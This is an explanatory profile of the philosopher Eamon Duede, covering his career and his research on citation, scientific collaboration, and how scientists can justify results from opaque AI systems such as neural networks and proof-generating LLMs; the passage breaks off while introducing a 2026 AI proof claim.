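# Eamon Duede: Career and Work on AI in Scientific Discovery

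## How did Eamon Duede get from the University of Chicago to a philosophy post at Purdue?

Eamon Duede is a philosopher of science who studies how researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) and how it affects science. He is an assistant professor of philosophy at Purdue University in Indiana and holds a joint appointment at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory near Chicago. In most of his work, he asks how scientists can know things using tools they do not understand.

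The question belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of what knowledge is and what justifies a belief. The tools are mostly deep neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable weights that get their values from training on data, not from a programmer. A large language model (LLM) is a deep neural network that learns from text and produces text. Because nobody chose the weights one by one, a biologist may have a network that predicts the shapes of proteins very well and still be unable to explain how it reached a particular prediction.

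In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Duede asks which principles entitle scientists to trust such networks, rather than whether that trust can be justified. He argues that these principles are new to philosophy. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), he noted that philosophers had written mainly about the problems AI raises for science, while scientists had written mainly about the opportunities. He attributed this gap to a failure to examine how researchers actually work with AI. That diagnosis helps make sense of his career, which has taken him through an engineering school, a business school and a national laboratory.

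Purdue University's *Philosophy*, a page of faculty biographies, divides Duede's research into three streams. The first is theoretical and deals with the epistemology of new technologies, especially AI. The second is empirical and investigates what AI systems can contribute to scientific discovery and how well they do it. The third is in the science of science, which uses data on papers, citations, teams and places to study how people do research. In this stream, Duede tracks how knowledge and influence move between groups of experts and other audiences, and looks for the institutions and technologies that speed up or block that movement. His publications have a similar range, from the philosophy journals *Philosophy of Science* and *Synthese* to *Research Policy* and the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

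### Training in Chicago

According to the University of Chicago, Duede earned a BA with honors in philosophy at Loyola University Chicago. He then earned a joint PhD at the University of Chicago in philosophy and in conceptual and historical studies of science.

A graduate program called the Committee on Conceptual and Historical Studies of Science teaches the second of those subjects. A "committee" at Chicago grants degrees and draws its teachers from several departments. This one covers the history and philosophy of science and the relations between science and society. Its professors include the historian of science Lorraine Daston and the sociologist James Evans. In the program's catalog entry, *Committee on Conceptual and Historical Studies of Science*, the university distinguishes it from similar programs elsewhere by its emphasis on training in science itself. Students earn a master's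 degree in a science, mathematics, history or philosophy. Those who choose history or philosophy must also take six courses in a science or mathematics, at a level that suits their preparation.

The catalog gives the current rules, which may differ from those of Duede's student years. A student takes at least twelve courses, writes a research paper by the end of the second year and passes two qualifying examinations. The oral examination draws on readings from the disciplines that make up the field, and students usually concentrate on two, such as philosophy and sociology. First- and second-year students also attend an ungraded "Seminar on Important Things," which meets every two weeks and often discusses a recent book. The program handles joint degrees case by case. A student who wants one submits a petition and a plan of study with a timetable for the examinations and other requirements.

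The University of Chicago philosophy department's *Recent Job Placements* lists Duede among the graduates of 2022–23, with a dissertation titled "Epistemology of AI-Infused Science." The philosopher Kevin Davey chaired the dissertation committee, and the other members were Evans, the computer scientist Ian Foster and the philosopher Tom Pashby. Duede's PhilPeople profile, *Eamon Duede*, gives 2023 as the year of the doctorate.

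The topic was unusual for the department. Its four other graduates that year wrote on justice, legal positivism, Kant and Hegel's idea of nature, and Aristotle's theory of perception. No other dissertation title in the department's list, which goes back to 2008–09, mentions AI or computers. Davey, who was an examiner, later became Duede's co-author. PhilSci Archive's *Items where Author is "Duede, Eamon"* (2025), a listing from a repository for the philosophy of science, includes their 2024 paper on the role of AI in mathematical discovery.

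Duede also worked with Evans at Knowledge Lab, a Chicago research group that Evans directs. The lab uses AI, large data sets and crowdsourcing to study, among other things, how people build, use and discard knowledge. Its *Team* page lists Duede and Foster but gives no job title or dates for either. Duede's Purdue and Princeton biographies leave the lab out, so his title there and the length of his stay remain unclear.

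While at Chicago, Duede held a fellowship at the university's Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that pays for much of the country's basic research. Purdue reports the fellowship but does not give its dates or say what he worked on. His other program requires training in science, which makes an engineering fellowship less surprising for a philosophy student, but no record ties the fellowship to that requirement.

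At Chicago, Duede taught "The Science and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence." According to the university's published description, the course began with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things. It then covered the period of logic and expert systems, when programmers tried to write down the rules that a human specialist would follow. Recommender systems came next, along with early and current deep neural networks. Students were to learn how each kind of system works, what its builders hoped it would do, and what people thought it could teach them about cognition and intelligence. They also read philosophers who interpret or challenge the science. Finally, they read scientific papers based on research that used AI and discussed those papers as philosophy, which is close to what Duede asked of the whole profession in the 2023 paper.

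In 2022 the university's Data Science Institute named Duede a Rising Star in data science, a title that comes from an annual workshop. Rosengarten (2022) described that year's workshop in *Apply Now*, a call for applications on a mailing list for women in machine learning. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers would meet on November 14 and 15 to present their research, get to know faculty and hear frank career advice. The workshop aimed to advance the careers of exceptional data scientists before they moved into their next research or faculty post. The distinction therefore recognized promise at the end of a doctorate, and it came from Duede's own university. That it was for data science rather than philosophy suggests he had spent some of his time at Chicago on data science.

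### Harvard and Purdue

After Chicago, Duede became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard University with two affiliations, one of which was the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard Business School. Some biographies list the Harvard Business School AI Institute instead because the institute changed its name, according to a notice above its *James Mickens on why all data science is political*.

Duede's fellowship was also affiliated with Embedded EthiCS, a program that Harvard's philosophy and computer science departments share. It teaches ethics within computer science courses, and the teachers are philosophy postdoctoral fellows and graduate students. Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* explains this kind of teaching on the grounds that engineers cannot always fix a social or ethical problem after they have designed a system, so they need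 to consider it before anyone uses the system.

Purdue then hired him as a tenure-track assistant professor, the usual first step toward a permanent post in an American university. Neither Purdue nor Duede's own profile gives a start date, but he had joined the faculty by September 16, 2024, when the philosophy department posted a job advertisement, *Post Doc Research Associate of Philosophy AI*, that directed questions to "Prof. Eamon Duede." If the Harvard fellowship followed his 2023 doctorate, as postdoctoral fellowships normally do, it lasted less than two years.

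The advertisement invited applications from people with doctorates in philosophy or a related field such as computer science or mathematics. The person hired would research philosophical topics in AI, mathematics or "autonomous science," in which machines plan and run experiments with little human direction. Colleagues at national laboratories might take part. These topics are close to Duede's own interests, and the department was by then prepared to pay for a second person to work on them.

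Duede has since worked with at least one of Purdue's postdoctoral researchers, Daniel Friedman. Friedman is a Stanford-trained epistemologist who held a postdoctoral position in the philosophy of AI at Purdue and is due to become an assistant professor at the University of Iowa in fall 2026 (Purdue University, *Daniel Friedman*). In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman (2025) argue that some AI systems can properly be credited with scientific discoveries.

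He also has permanent colleagues with related interests. Corey Maley works on what computation is and whether brains perform it. Brett Karlan works on questions that connect the philosophy of cognitive science and AI with epistemology and ethics. Purdue University's *Philosophy Directory* lists Duede's fields as the philosophy of AI, the philosophy of science, computational social science, and epistemology and metaphysics. Computational social science, which includes the data studies of research, is an unusual field for a philosophy department.

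The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Google and Amazon, among others, have funded the research. Readers should know that Google and Amazon sell AI systems, although this does not discredit work on what AI can do for science.

### Argonne and Princeton

Duede's joint appointment at Argonne is a working position in the laboratory's Data Science and Learning Division, listed as part-time on his PhilPeople profile. In Purdue University's *Philosophy of Technology*, the department says he works closely with computer scientists, natural scientists and applied AI researchers to develop and evaluate new computational systems for science. These systems are currently LLMs and agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps, often with an LLM choosing what to do next).

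The stated aim is to make such systems sensitive to the "disciplinary aims and values" of different sciences. A chemist looking for molecules worth testing may find a tool useful even if it is wrong nine times out of ten, because laboratory tests will weed out the failures. A historian of science who wants an accurate summary of an archive has no such check, and needs a different tool, or at least a different way to judge whether the tool is any good. Philosophers of science are used to asking what researchers in a field are trying to find out and what they accept as evidence, which has to be settled before anyone can decide what counts as good performance in each case.

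Working at Argonne also helps Duede's philosophy. A philosopher who relies on published papers sees the finished result and the researchers' account of how they reached it. Someone inside the laboratory can also see which model they tried first, how they checked it and what they threw away. If Duede is right that philosophers misjudge AI because they have not looked hard enough at scientific practice, Argonne is a good place to look. But a person who helps to build systems for science has some stake in their turning out to be useful. Duede therefore has to support his more optimistic conclusions about AI with arguments and data, and cannot rely on his experience at the laboratory.

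Duede's links with Chicago have outlasted his degree. *Eamon Duede*, a page from the Neubauer Collegium, a research institute for culture and society at the University of Chicago, lists him as a collaborator on one of its projects. The Collegium's biography of him is almost word for word the same as Purdue's, and his PhilPeople profile has the same description of his research in the first person. These pages probably all derive from a text he wrote, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. The dissertation record and the dated job advertisement do not depend on that text.

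For the 2026–27 academic year, Duede is also at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which studies digital technologies in public life. *CITP Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* names him as one of three visiting faculty members. He has kept his posts at Purdue and Argonne, which PhilPeople lists alongside Princeton.

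## What did Duede's work at Knowledge Lab show about how science is done?

Knowledge Lab's director, James Evans, studies how groups of people come to know things. His University of Chicago faculty profile, *James Evans*, lists his topics as where people direct their attention, where new ideas come from, how people reach agreement, and how certainty and doubt build up. He uses machine learning and models of social networks to study more people and texts than anyone could interview or read.

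These topics are close to epistemology. A philosopher might ask what justifies a scientist in believing a result, while Evans asks how thousands of scientists come to treat it as settled. Duede was listing Knowledge Lab as an affiliation by 2015, eight years before his doctorate.

He also worked on the lab's infrastructure, building Cloud Kotta with Yadu Babuji, Kyle Chard and Aaron Gerow. The system lets approved researchers analyze restricted data on rented Amazon computers. Babuji, Chard and colleagues reported in *Cloud Kotta* (2016) that it cost up to 16 times less than a fixed set of machines. Dozens of researchers and students used more than a quarter of a million hours of processor time on it in about a year, according to *Enabling Interactive Analytics of Secure Data using Cloud Kotta* (2017).

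### Which journals does Wikipedia cite?

Duede worked on three large data studies with Misha Teplitskiy, then a sociologist at Chicago and Knowledge Lab and now at the University of Michigan. In the earliest, they and Grace Lu, also of Knowledge Lab, asked which research reaches the public through Wikipedia, and whether its editors tend to cite the journals scientists respect most or those that are free to read.

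*Amplifying the Impact of Open Access* (Teplitskiy, Lu and Duede, 2015; journal version 2017) started with the 250 highest-impact journals in each of 26 fields. Removing overlaps and journals on topics that Wikipedia's editors had shown no interest in left 4,721 journals, with about 19.4 million articles. Of these journals, 335 were open access, meaning that anyone can read them free. The team searched a November 2014 copy of the English Wikipedia and found references to 32,361 of the articles. On average, editors had cited 0.19% of a journal's articles, and they had never cited 2,005 of the journals.

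Among journals in the same field with the same impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), articles in open access journals had 47% higher odds of being referenced on Wikipedia. Because such references are rare, this amounts to a rise from, say, 0.19% of articles to 0.28%. If one journal's impact factor was about 2.7 times another's, its articles had 88% higher odds of being referenced. Editors were therefore sharing prestigious research that most readers could not afford, while also favoring research that was already free.

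The study looked at a single point in time, and nobody had randomly assigned journals to be free or paywalled, so open access journals may just publish more of what an encyclopedia needs. The measure of access was also coarse. The team classified each article by its journal's policy, but many authors post free copies of paywalled articles. If Wikipedia's editors prefer those copies too, the true advantage of free access is larger than 47%. Teplitskiy and colleagues proposed a better test that would follow articles a journal had randomly made free or paywalled.

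Yang (2023), in *Open Access Improves the Dissemination of Science*, later found that open access articles were about 65% more likely than closed ones to appear in the English Wikipedia's references, after controlling for other factors. This strengthens the evidence for the association, but the open and closed articles may still differ in ways the study didn't control for.

### What does a citation mean?

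Scientists' reasons for citing are harder to infer, even though universities and funders count citations as a measure of influence. An author may cite a paper because it inspired a project, or add it at the last minute to reassure a reviewer. Teplitskiy, Duede, Michael Menietti and Karim Lakhani asked authors why they cited the papers they did. They released the results as a preprint, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), and then in the journal *Research Policy* as *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (2022).

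In early 2018 the team emailed 63,049 scientists and scholars who had published papers in 2015. The 9,380 who responded rated 17,154 references, mostly to work in 15 fields. The team asked each person to rate how much two references had influenced one of their papers, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). With two ratings from the same person, the team could account for differences in what people count as influence.

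About 54% of the references had scored only 1 or 2. References to highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence, a score of 4 or 5. The chance was 6.2% for a paper with one citation, 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6% for a paper with 10,000. This pattern favored the explanation that authors take fame as a sign of quality and read famous papers with more care, over the explanation that they cite famous papers for show without reading them closely, in which case high citation counts would exaggerate influence.

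The team ran an experiment inside the survey to test whether citation counts themselves affect what people think of a paper. A random 15% of respondents saw each reference's citation count and its rank in its field before they rated its quality. For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, seeing the figures lowered ratings of overall quality, significance, novelty and generalizability. Ratings of validity also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain. For papers in the top half, the figures made little difference.

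The effects were small, between 0.15 and 0.23 standard deviations. Teplitskiy and colleagues think they would be larger in ordinary use, because these respondents had already cited the papers and many probably knew roughly how popular they were. The team estimated that displaying citation counts lowers the perceived quality of about 90% of papers. They assumed that the effect changes at a steady rate from the least to the most cited papers. In the simpler comparison between the more and less cited halves, there was evidence of harm only to the less cited half.

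Because the team assigned the figures at random, the experiment shows that low citation counts cause people to think less of a paper. It cannot show the same for how closely people read a paper or how much they learn from it, since the respondents had read the papers years earlier. Both were correlated with citation counts in the survey, but a very good paper could attract citations and careful readers without either causing the other. People may also misremember what influenced them, or give the answer that sounds respectable. The team checked for this second problem and found that seeing a high citation count did not raise the influence people reported.

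Duede's training shows in how the team interpreted the timing of citations. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which researchers find ideas and hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they test and support a claim. The preprint applies this distinction to reading and calls the early phase "pursuit". Researchers found about 58% of their references before a project began or in its early stages, relatively often through colleagues and talks. Later they relied more on database searches, and the papers they found that way influenced them less. The preprint credits Duede with conceptualization, data curation and writing, Teplitskiy and Menietti with data analysis, and Lakhani with conceptualization, methods and writing. It does not specify who suggested the philosophical distinction.

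The two main collaborators stressed different sides of the result. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Popular research papers influence future research more than hidden gem studies* (2022), Teplitskiy said of truly famous papers that "those are really driving the bus." In the blog post *citation counts reinforce the influence of highly cited papers* (2022), Duede was more worried about less famous papers. He wrote that databases show citation counts beside their search results, so a lot of potentially influential work may go unread for reasons unrelated to its quality. That is plausible, but the survey covered only papers that somebody had cited, so it provides little evidence about papers that nobody reads.

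### Does it help to work in the same place?

The same survey had asked how people found the papers they cited. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when universities were deciding how much work could stay online, Duede, Teplitskiy, Lakhani and Evans used the survey to study physical distance in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021). They analyzed about 12,000 references, located the institutions of the citing and cited authors, and sorted the pairs into same department, same institution, same city, same country and the rest of the world. To measure how much two papers differed in content, they used a program that turns a title and abstract into 300 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers.

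Influence was highest when the citing and cited authors worked at the same institution but in different departments. It was lower within a department, and the team suggests this is probably because close colleagues know too many of the same things to surprise each other. It was also lower across a city or a country. Knowing the cited author personally multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by 1.8.

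Duede and colleagues report that sharing an institution multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by 8.63, but in their model this headline figure applies to two papers with no similarity in content. For papers with nearly identical content, the same equation gives a factor of about 2.8. Most papers resemble the work they cite, so the typical advantage is well below 8.63. The benefit of intellectual distance is clearest within an institution. Between institutions, similarity slightly raised influence in one of the team's models and slightly lowered it in another.

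These researchers were not randomly assigned to campuses, and the survey left out papers that people had read but not cited. This omission could produce much of the pattern. A chemist cites other chemists for many routine reasons, but may cite a historian across campus only when the historian's work influenced the chemist's own. The average influence of the historian's work would then look high even if working nearby had no special effect.

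The team presented the study as an answer to a 2021 *New York Times* article that had found no evidence that chance meetings at the office boost innovation. It is only a partial answer, because the team asked respondents whether they had found a paper through a colleague, a talk or a database, but not whether they had met anyone by accident. Some of the most influential references came from a supervisor or a past collaborator rather than a chance meeting.

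Later work by others points the same way. Scientific American's *Collaborating in Person May Spark More Innovative Research* describes a *Nature* study of remote teams by Lingfei Wu and colleagues. They analyzed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than on-site teams, according to Scimex's *Eureka moments could be less likely if scientists aren't in the room*. Their study looked at co-authors, while Duede's team studied readers. Wu is also on Knowledge Lab's list of people, so the study is not an entirely independent check.

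### Discovery as a conversation

*The Social Abduction of Science* (Duede and Evans, 2021) offers a theory of why work from a distant field would matter so much. Abduction is the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. If the hypothesis were true, the fact would be routine, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

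Duede and Evans's main example is Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895. Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays when a screen a few feet away began to glow. The cause of the glow passed through shielding, and magnets did not deflect it. Only someone who knew how cathode rays ought to behave would have found this surprising. Röntgen had that knowledge, but he knew of nothing else that behaved like these new rays, so he named them "X" for unknown. They call this a "lame and partial abduction."

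Duede and Evans think Röntgen's position is typical. Recognizing that something is wrong with a field's theories takes years of training, which leaves little time to learn ideas from other fields that might explain the problem. An insider who notices an anomaly is therefore poorly placed to resolve it, while an outsider may know the right idea without realizing that anyone needs it. When the two talk, the outsider can explain what surprised the insider. Duede and Evans call this a "social syllogism" because two people hold the premises of a single inference.

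This also gives Duede and Evans a reply to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1958 that the new hypothesis already appears in the premises of an abduction, so abduction cannot be its source. They answer that the outsider can already have a hypothesis that is new to the insider. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody in the conversation still has to see that the outsider's idea fits the insider's problem, and that is a large part of what an account of discovery should explain.

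The best evidence Duede and Evans cite is a 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After such a death, outsiders published more in the scientist's subfield, and other researchers cited those articles heavily. This did not happen where the scientist's former collaborators still controlled journals or funding. The study shows that outsiders can change a field when insiders stop blocking them, but not how many discoveries begin in conversation. Duede and Evans accept that some people, such as Alexander Fleming with penicillin, explain a surprising finding alone.

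Funders often urge researchers to work across disciplines. The theory implies that if everyone did so all the time, fields would gradually lose the differences that make outsiders useful. Duede and Evans therefore defend separate disciplines, even somewhat clannish ones, as a source of ideas for other fields.

### When agreement adds little

Too much contact among scientists can also weaken the testing of claims. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue that the more scientists work together, the less their agreement should add to our confidence. Laboratories that share data, methods and former students may also share a mistake, so when several of them confirm a finding, they may provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this "illusory robustness."

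Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a laboratory's test gives the right answer 80% of the time. One positive result raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 80%. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds by four, so three give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If all three laboratories analyze the same data in the same way, the second and third results add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

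Now suppose the laboratories are equally likely to be independent or to be, in effect, repeating one test. If the claim is true, the probability that all three report a positive result is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.656. If it is false, the probability is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.104. The odds are then about 6.3 to 1.

| Relation between the laboratories | Probability the claim is true if three agree | If ten agree |
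|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| Even chance of repeating one test | 86% | 82% |
| Repeating one test | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, agreement among ten laboratories is slightly less convincing than agreement among three, because ten independent tests, each wrong a fifth of the time, would rarely all agree. Perfect agreement is therefore a sign that the tests are not independent.

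Duede and Evans think scientists cannot solve this problem just by working apart, because they also need to trust each other. Nobody on a large team can check everything, so its members rely on colleagues whose training and methods they recognize. Duede and Evans call the situation a paradox because they think building that trust makes researchers more alike. This step in their argument is the most open to doubt, because two laboratories can agree on what counts as good evidence and still use different instruments and data. They then have grounds for trust without sharing every source of error.

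The chapter cites a 2019 paper by Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and Evans, whose title reports that centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results. The chapter itself presents no new data on replication. Duede and Evans also argue that the open science movement, which asks researchers to share data and code so that others can check their work, can make the problem worse. In their account, early data sets and programs become the standard, and alternatives lose funding. Sharing makes it easier to catch an error in a particular analysis, but the danger they describe arises when researchers check the same data instead of collecting new data.

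Based on the proximity study, they recommend that universities keep bringing people from different fields together in person. They also recommend that students be free to try new combinations of problems and methods, even though some will fail and may need a safety net. They think funders should have something like a competition policy, so that important findings get independent tests and no single group controls a problem.

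The last proposal concerns AI, which Duede and Evans discussed again in their 2025 essay "After science". They suggest building AI that looks for hypotheses where human researchers are not looking, which they call "alien intelligence." They also warn that most AI for science relies on deep neural networks, increasingly ones with the same design as LLMs. Scientists who get the same answer from several such systems may have much less confirmation than they think.

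## When does Duede think results from uninterpretable AI can be trusted?

Agreement among similar AI systems may add little evidence, so scientists also need a way to judge a single system, usually without being able to follow how it works. Duede thinks the standard should depend on how they use the output. If a neural network only suggests an idea, they can test the idea in the usual ways without understanding the network. If they treat the output as a finding, they need a reason to believe it, and he thinks a good track record is too weak a reason. He and Kevin Davey argue that in mathematics, a program that checks proofs can provide a better one.

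### What is hidden in a trained network

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether to believe its results. A neural network is opaque in this sense even though anyone who has the file can read every weight and, with enough patience, repeat every calculation, because the weights do not show what rule the network follows. A single weight in a deep neural network usually cannot be interpreted the way a coefficient in a simple statistical model can. In a model of house prices, for example, one coefficient might be the amount that each extra square meter adds to the price.

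The philosopher Kathleen Creel separates three things that people might know about a computation. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means seeing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency means knowing what the machine did on a particular occasion. Using Creel's distinctions, Duede says that a trained network lacks algorithmic transparency because training produces the rule without anyone writing it down. It also lacks structural transparency, because nobody can say how the weights carry out an unknown rule.

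### Why AI is not like a telescope or a colleague

Scientists already rely on many things they do not fully understand, including instruments and the word of experts in other fields. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argued that neither kind of trust carries over to deep neural networks.

He started with the simplest reason for trust, a good track record. Researchers normally test a network on data they held back from training, but networks with equally good test scores can behave very differently on new data. In some fields, extreme events are so common and varied that a test set will miss many of them. Scientists who cannot see the rule a network follows have trouble predicting which unfamiliar cases it will get wrong.

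People can trust some instruments because a physical process connects the instrument to what it measures. When radiation enters a Geiger counter, it frees electrons in a gas, which free more electrons until there is a measurable charge. Users don't need to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. A neural network has no physical link of this kind to the protein or earthquake it describes. It is a mathematical function, and would give the same answer if someone worked it out on paper.

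In that respect it resembles a computer simulation, which Duede also counts as an instrument. But scientists trust a simulation because they know which equations it solves, how it approximates the solution and when the approximation works. They have no comparable knowledge of the principles behind a trained network.

Trust in experts depends on the reasons behind their claims. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. The mathematician's reputation matters only as a sign that a good proof exists, and somebody has to be able to examine that proof. Duede is willing to suppose that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can examine them, so the network's reputation can't support trust in the way the mathematician's does.

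Duede takes AI's successes as good evidence that trust in it can be justified, and suggests that researchers may find the justification by observing and experimenting on networks, as they do with natural systems. This part of the argument is underdeveloped. A critic could reply that a trained network is as fixed as a telescope, so careful testing could establish its limits in much the same way. Duede's best answer is that scientists do not yet know what makes these networks generalize well, so they do not know which tests would be enough.

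### Using a network to find ideas

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede argued that scientists can often avoid the problem of opacity, because it matters in the context of justification but need not matter in the context of discovery. If biologists take a network's prediction of a protein's shape as their result, they need support for the prediction itself, but if scientists use a network's output only to find a hypothesis to consider, they can support that hypothesis in other ways.

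His main example is a 2021 study of knots by Alex Davies and colleagues. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric and others are algebraic, including a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined a connection between the two kinds but had no evidence for it and no precise conjecture.

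The team trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the signature and the invariants were probably related. The team then used saliency analysis to measure how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. It responded most to three quantities that describe the geometry close to the knot: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ.

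From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured a relationship between slope and signature, constructed knots that violated their first version, and revised it. Finally they proved that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow that space gets. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. Its proof does not use the network, so its validity does not depend on how the mathematicians arrived at the conjecture.

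One objection is that saliency analysis is a way of interpreting the network, so the network was not really opaque. Duede replies that the team applied it only to the inputs, whose meaning they already knew. They could have found the same three quantities more slowly by trying different combinations of inputs. In any case, the proof does not depend on the analysis.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) is much more skeptical of saliency analysis inside a network. Even when a map highlights an eagle's beak and white head, the network may be relying on the blurry background common in wildlife photographs. It is hard to tell when this is happening, and researchers may wrongly conclude from the map that the network has learned the concepts of a beak and a white head.

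His reply to the objection works for justification. For discovery, it shows that the mathematicians did not need the network's rule but still needed inputs they understood. A network trained on pictures of knots might have predicted the signature equally well but given them much less guidance on where to look.

### A weaker example from earthquakes

Duede's other example is a 2018 study in which Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. The network scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. Three quantities related to stress in the ground accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. According to Duede, this gave geophysicists new physical insight and a reason to revise their theory, which they could then justify by the normal standards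 of their field.

The network was unnecessary, however. Mignan and Broccardo (2019) showed in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* that a simple statistical model with two adjustable parameters, compared with the network's 13,451, also scores 0.85. A similarly simple model that used distance and the average slip in the main earthquake instead of stress scored 0.86. According to their later review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), the network's 12 inputs were calculated from stress, so it is less surprising than Duede suggests that stress quantities could account for its forecasts.

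Duede's general claim still holds, because a simple model can also prompt scientists to improve a theory that they then justify independently. But the case is poor evidence that deep learning can discover what simpler methods would miss. The physical insight is also in doubt, since a model without stress did slightly better. Mignan and Broccardo's finding was three years old when Duede finished the paper, which does not discuss it.

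### When is a suggestion worth following?

Even if scientists may take ideas from an opaque network, they still have to decide which ones are worth pursuing. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) build on Duede's work with a simple model in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*. They define an idea's "pursuitworthiness" as the expected value of the knowledge gained by pursuing it, minus the expected practical cost.

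Suppose proving a conjecture would be worth 10 units, an attempt uses resources worth 2, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1. If a network's results raise the chance to 40%, the expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, and the mathematicians should try. A network can also make an attempt worthwhile by reducing the resources needed or by suggesting an idea whose success would be more valuable.

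Duede thinks good performance on test data is enough to guide which ideas scientists pursue, but Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think it is only one consideration. A suggestion that fits well with what scientists already know may deserve attention even if the network's test results are mixed. A network with excellent test results may also mislead. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, sometimes predicts a stable shape for a part of a protein that has none, which can lead biologists to run useless experiments. This suggests that opacity is a problem in discovery too, because it makes bad suggestions harder to recognize in advance.

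### Can a computer give us a priori knowledge?

In the knot study, people wrote the proof. AI systems can now write proofs too, and some of their proofs may be too long for anyone to read. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) asked whether a computer's report that a theorem is true can give people a priori knowledge of it, meaning knowledge justified by reasoning rather than observation.

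Duede and Davey begin with the Four Color Theorem, the theorem that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, which are diagrams of points joined by lines. A supercomputer took more than a month to check them. Duede and Davey write that it checked that four colors were enough for each graph. It actually checked a more technical property, but the difference does not affect their argument.

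The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the theorem empirical knowledge. Nobody could check the whole proof by hand, so believing it also required believing that carefully written programs reliably give true answers. People learn that from experience, as they learn that a thermometer is accurate.

Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician may remember having already proved a smaller result. They rely on the reasoning they remember without first testing their memory, and are entitled to do so unless they have a reason for doubt. The finished proof contains no premise about their memory. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle say which graph it was checking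 and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Programmers did have to test the computer, but on this view the tests only established that it was doing the mathematicians' reasoning, and are not premises in the proof.

In a hypothetical variation, a neural network does the same job. It has learned from examples which graphs four colors are enough for, has never made a mistake, and reports that four colors are enough for all 1,834. People know how the training worked, since students program it as an exercise, but not what procedure the trained network uses, so they cannot treat its answer as the result of their own reasoning. Its perfect record gives them strong inductive support, meaning support from past success. Burge's comparison is a mathematical genius who is always right but whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey do not think believing such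 a person amounts to mathematical knowledge.

People can sometimes solve the problem by checking the output themselves. An LLM helped researchers find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. Once mathematicians had checked the set, they knew a priori that it existed.

For a proof too long to read, Duede and Davey propose using a proof checker. The LLM has to write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every step explicit. A separate program then checks that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each step follows by an accepted rule. People understand how this program works, just as Appel and Haken understood theirs, so a successful check gives them a priori knowledge that a correct proof exists, from which it follows that the theorem is true. As in the knot study, people justify an opaque system's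 result with something they understand.

The argument depends on Burge's comparison with memory. Anyone who agrees with Tymoczko will think the checker provides empirical knowledge too. They could still accept the practical advice, because a program's check of every step is much better evidence than an LLM's reputation.

### An AI proof from October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A computer can always try all 2ⁿ combinations. The hypothesis was that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every algorithm needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps.

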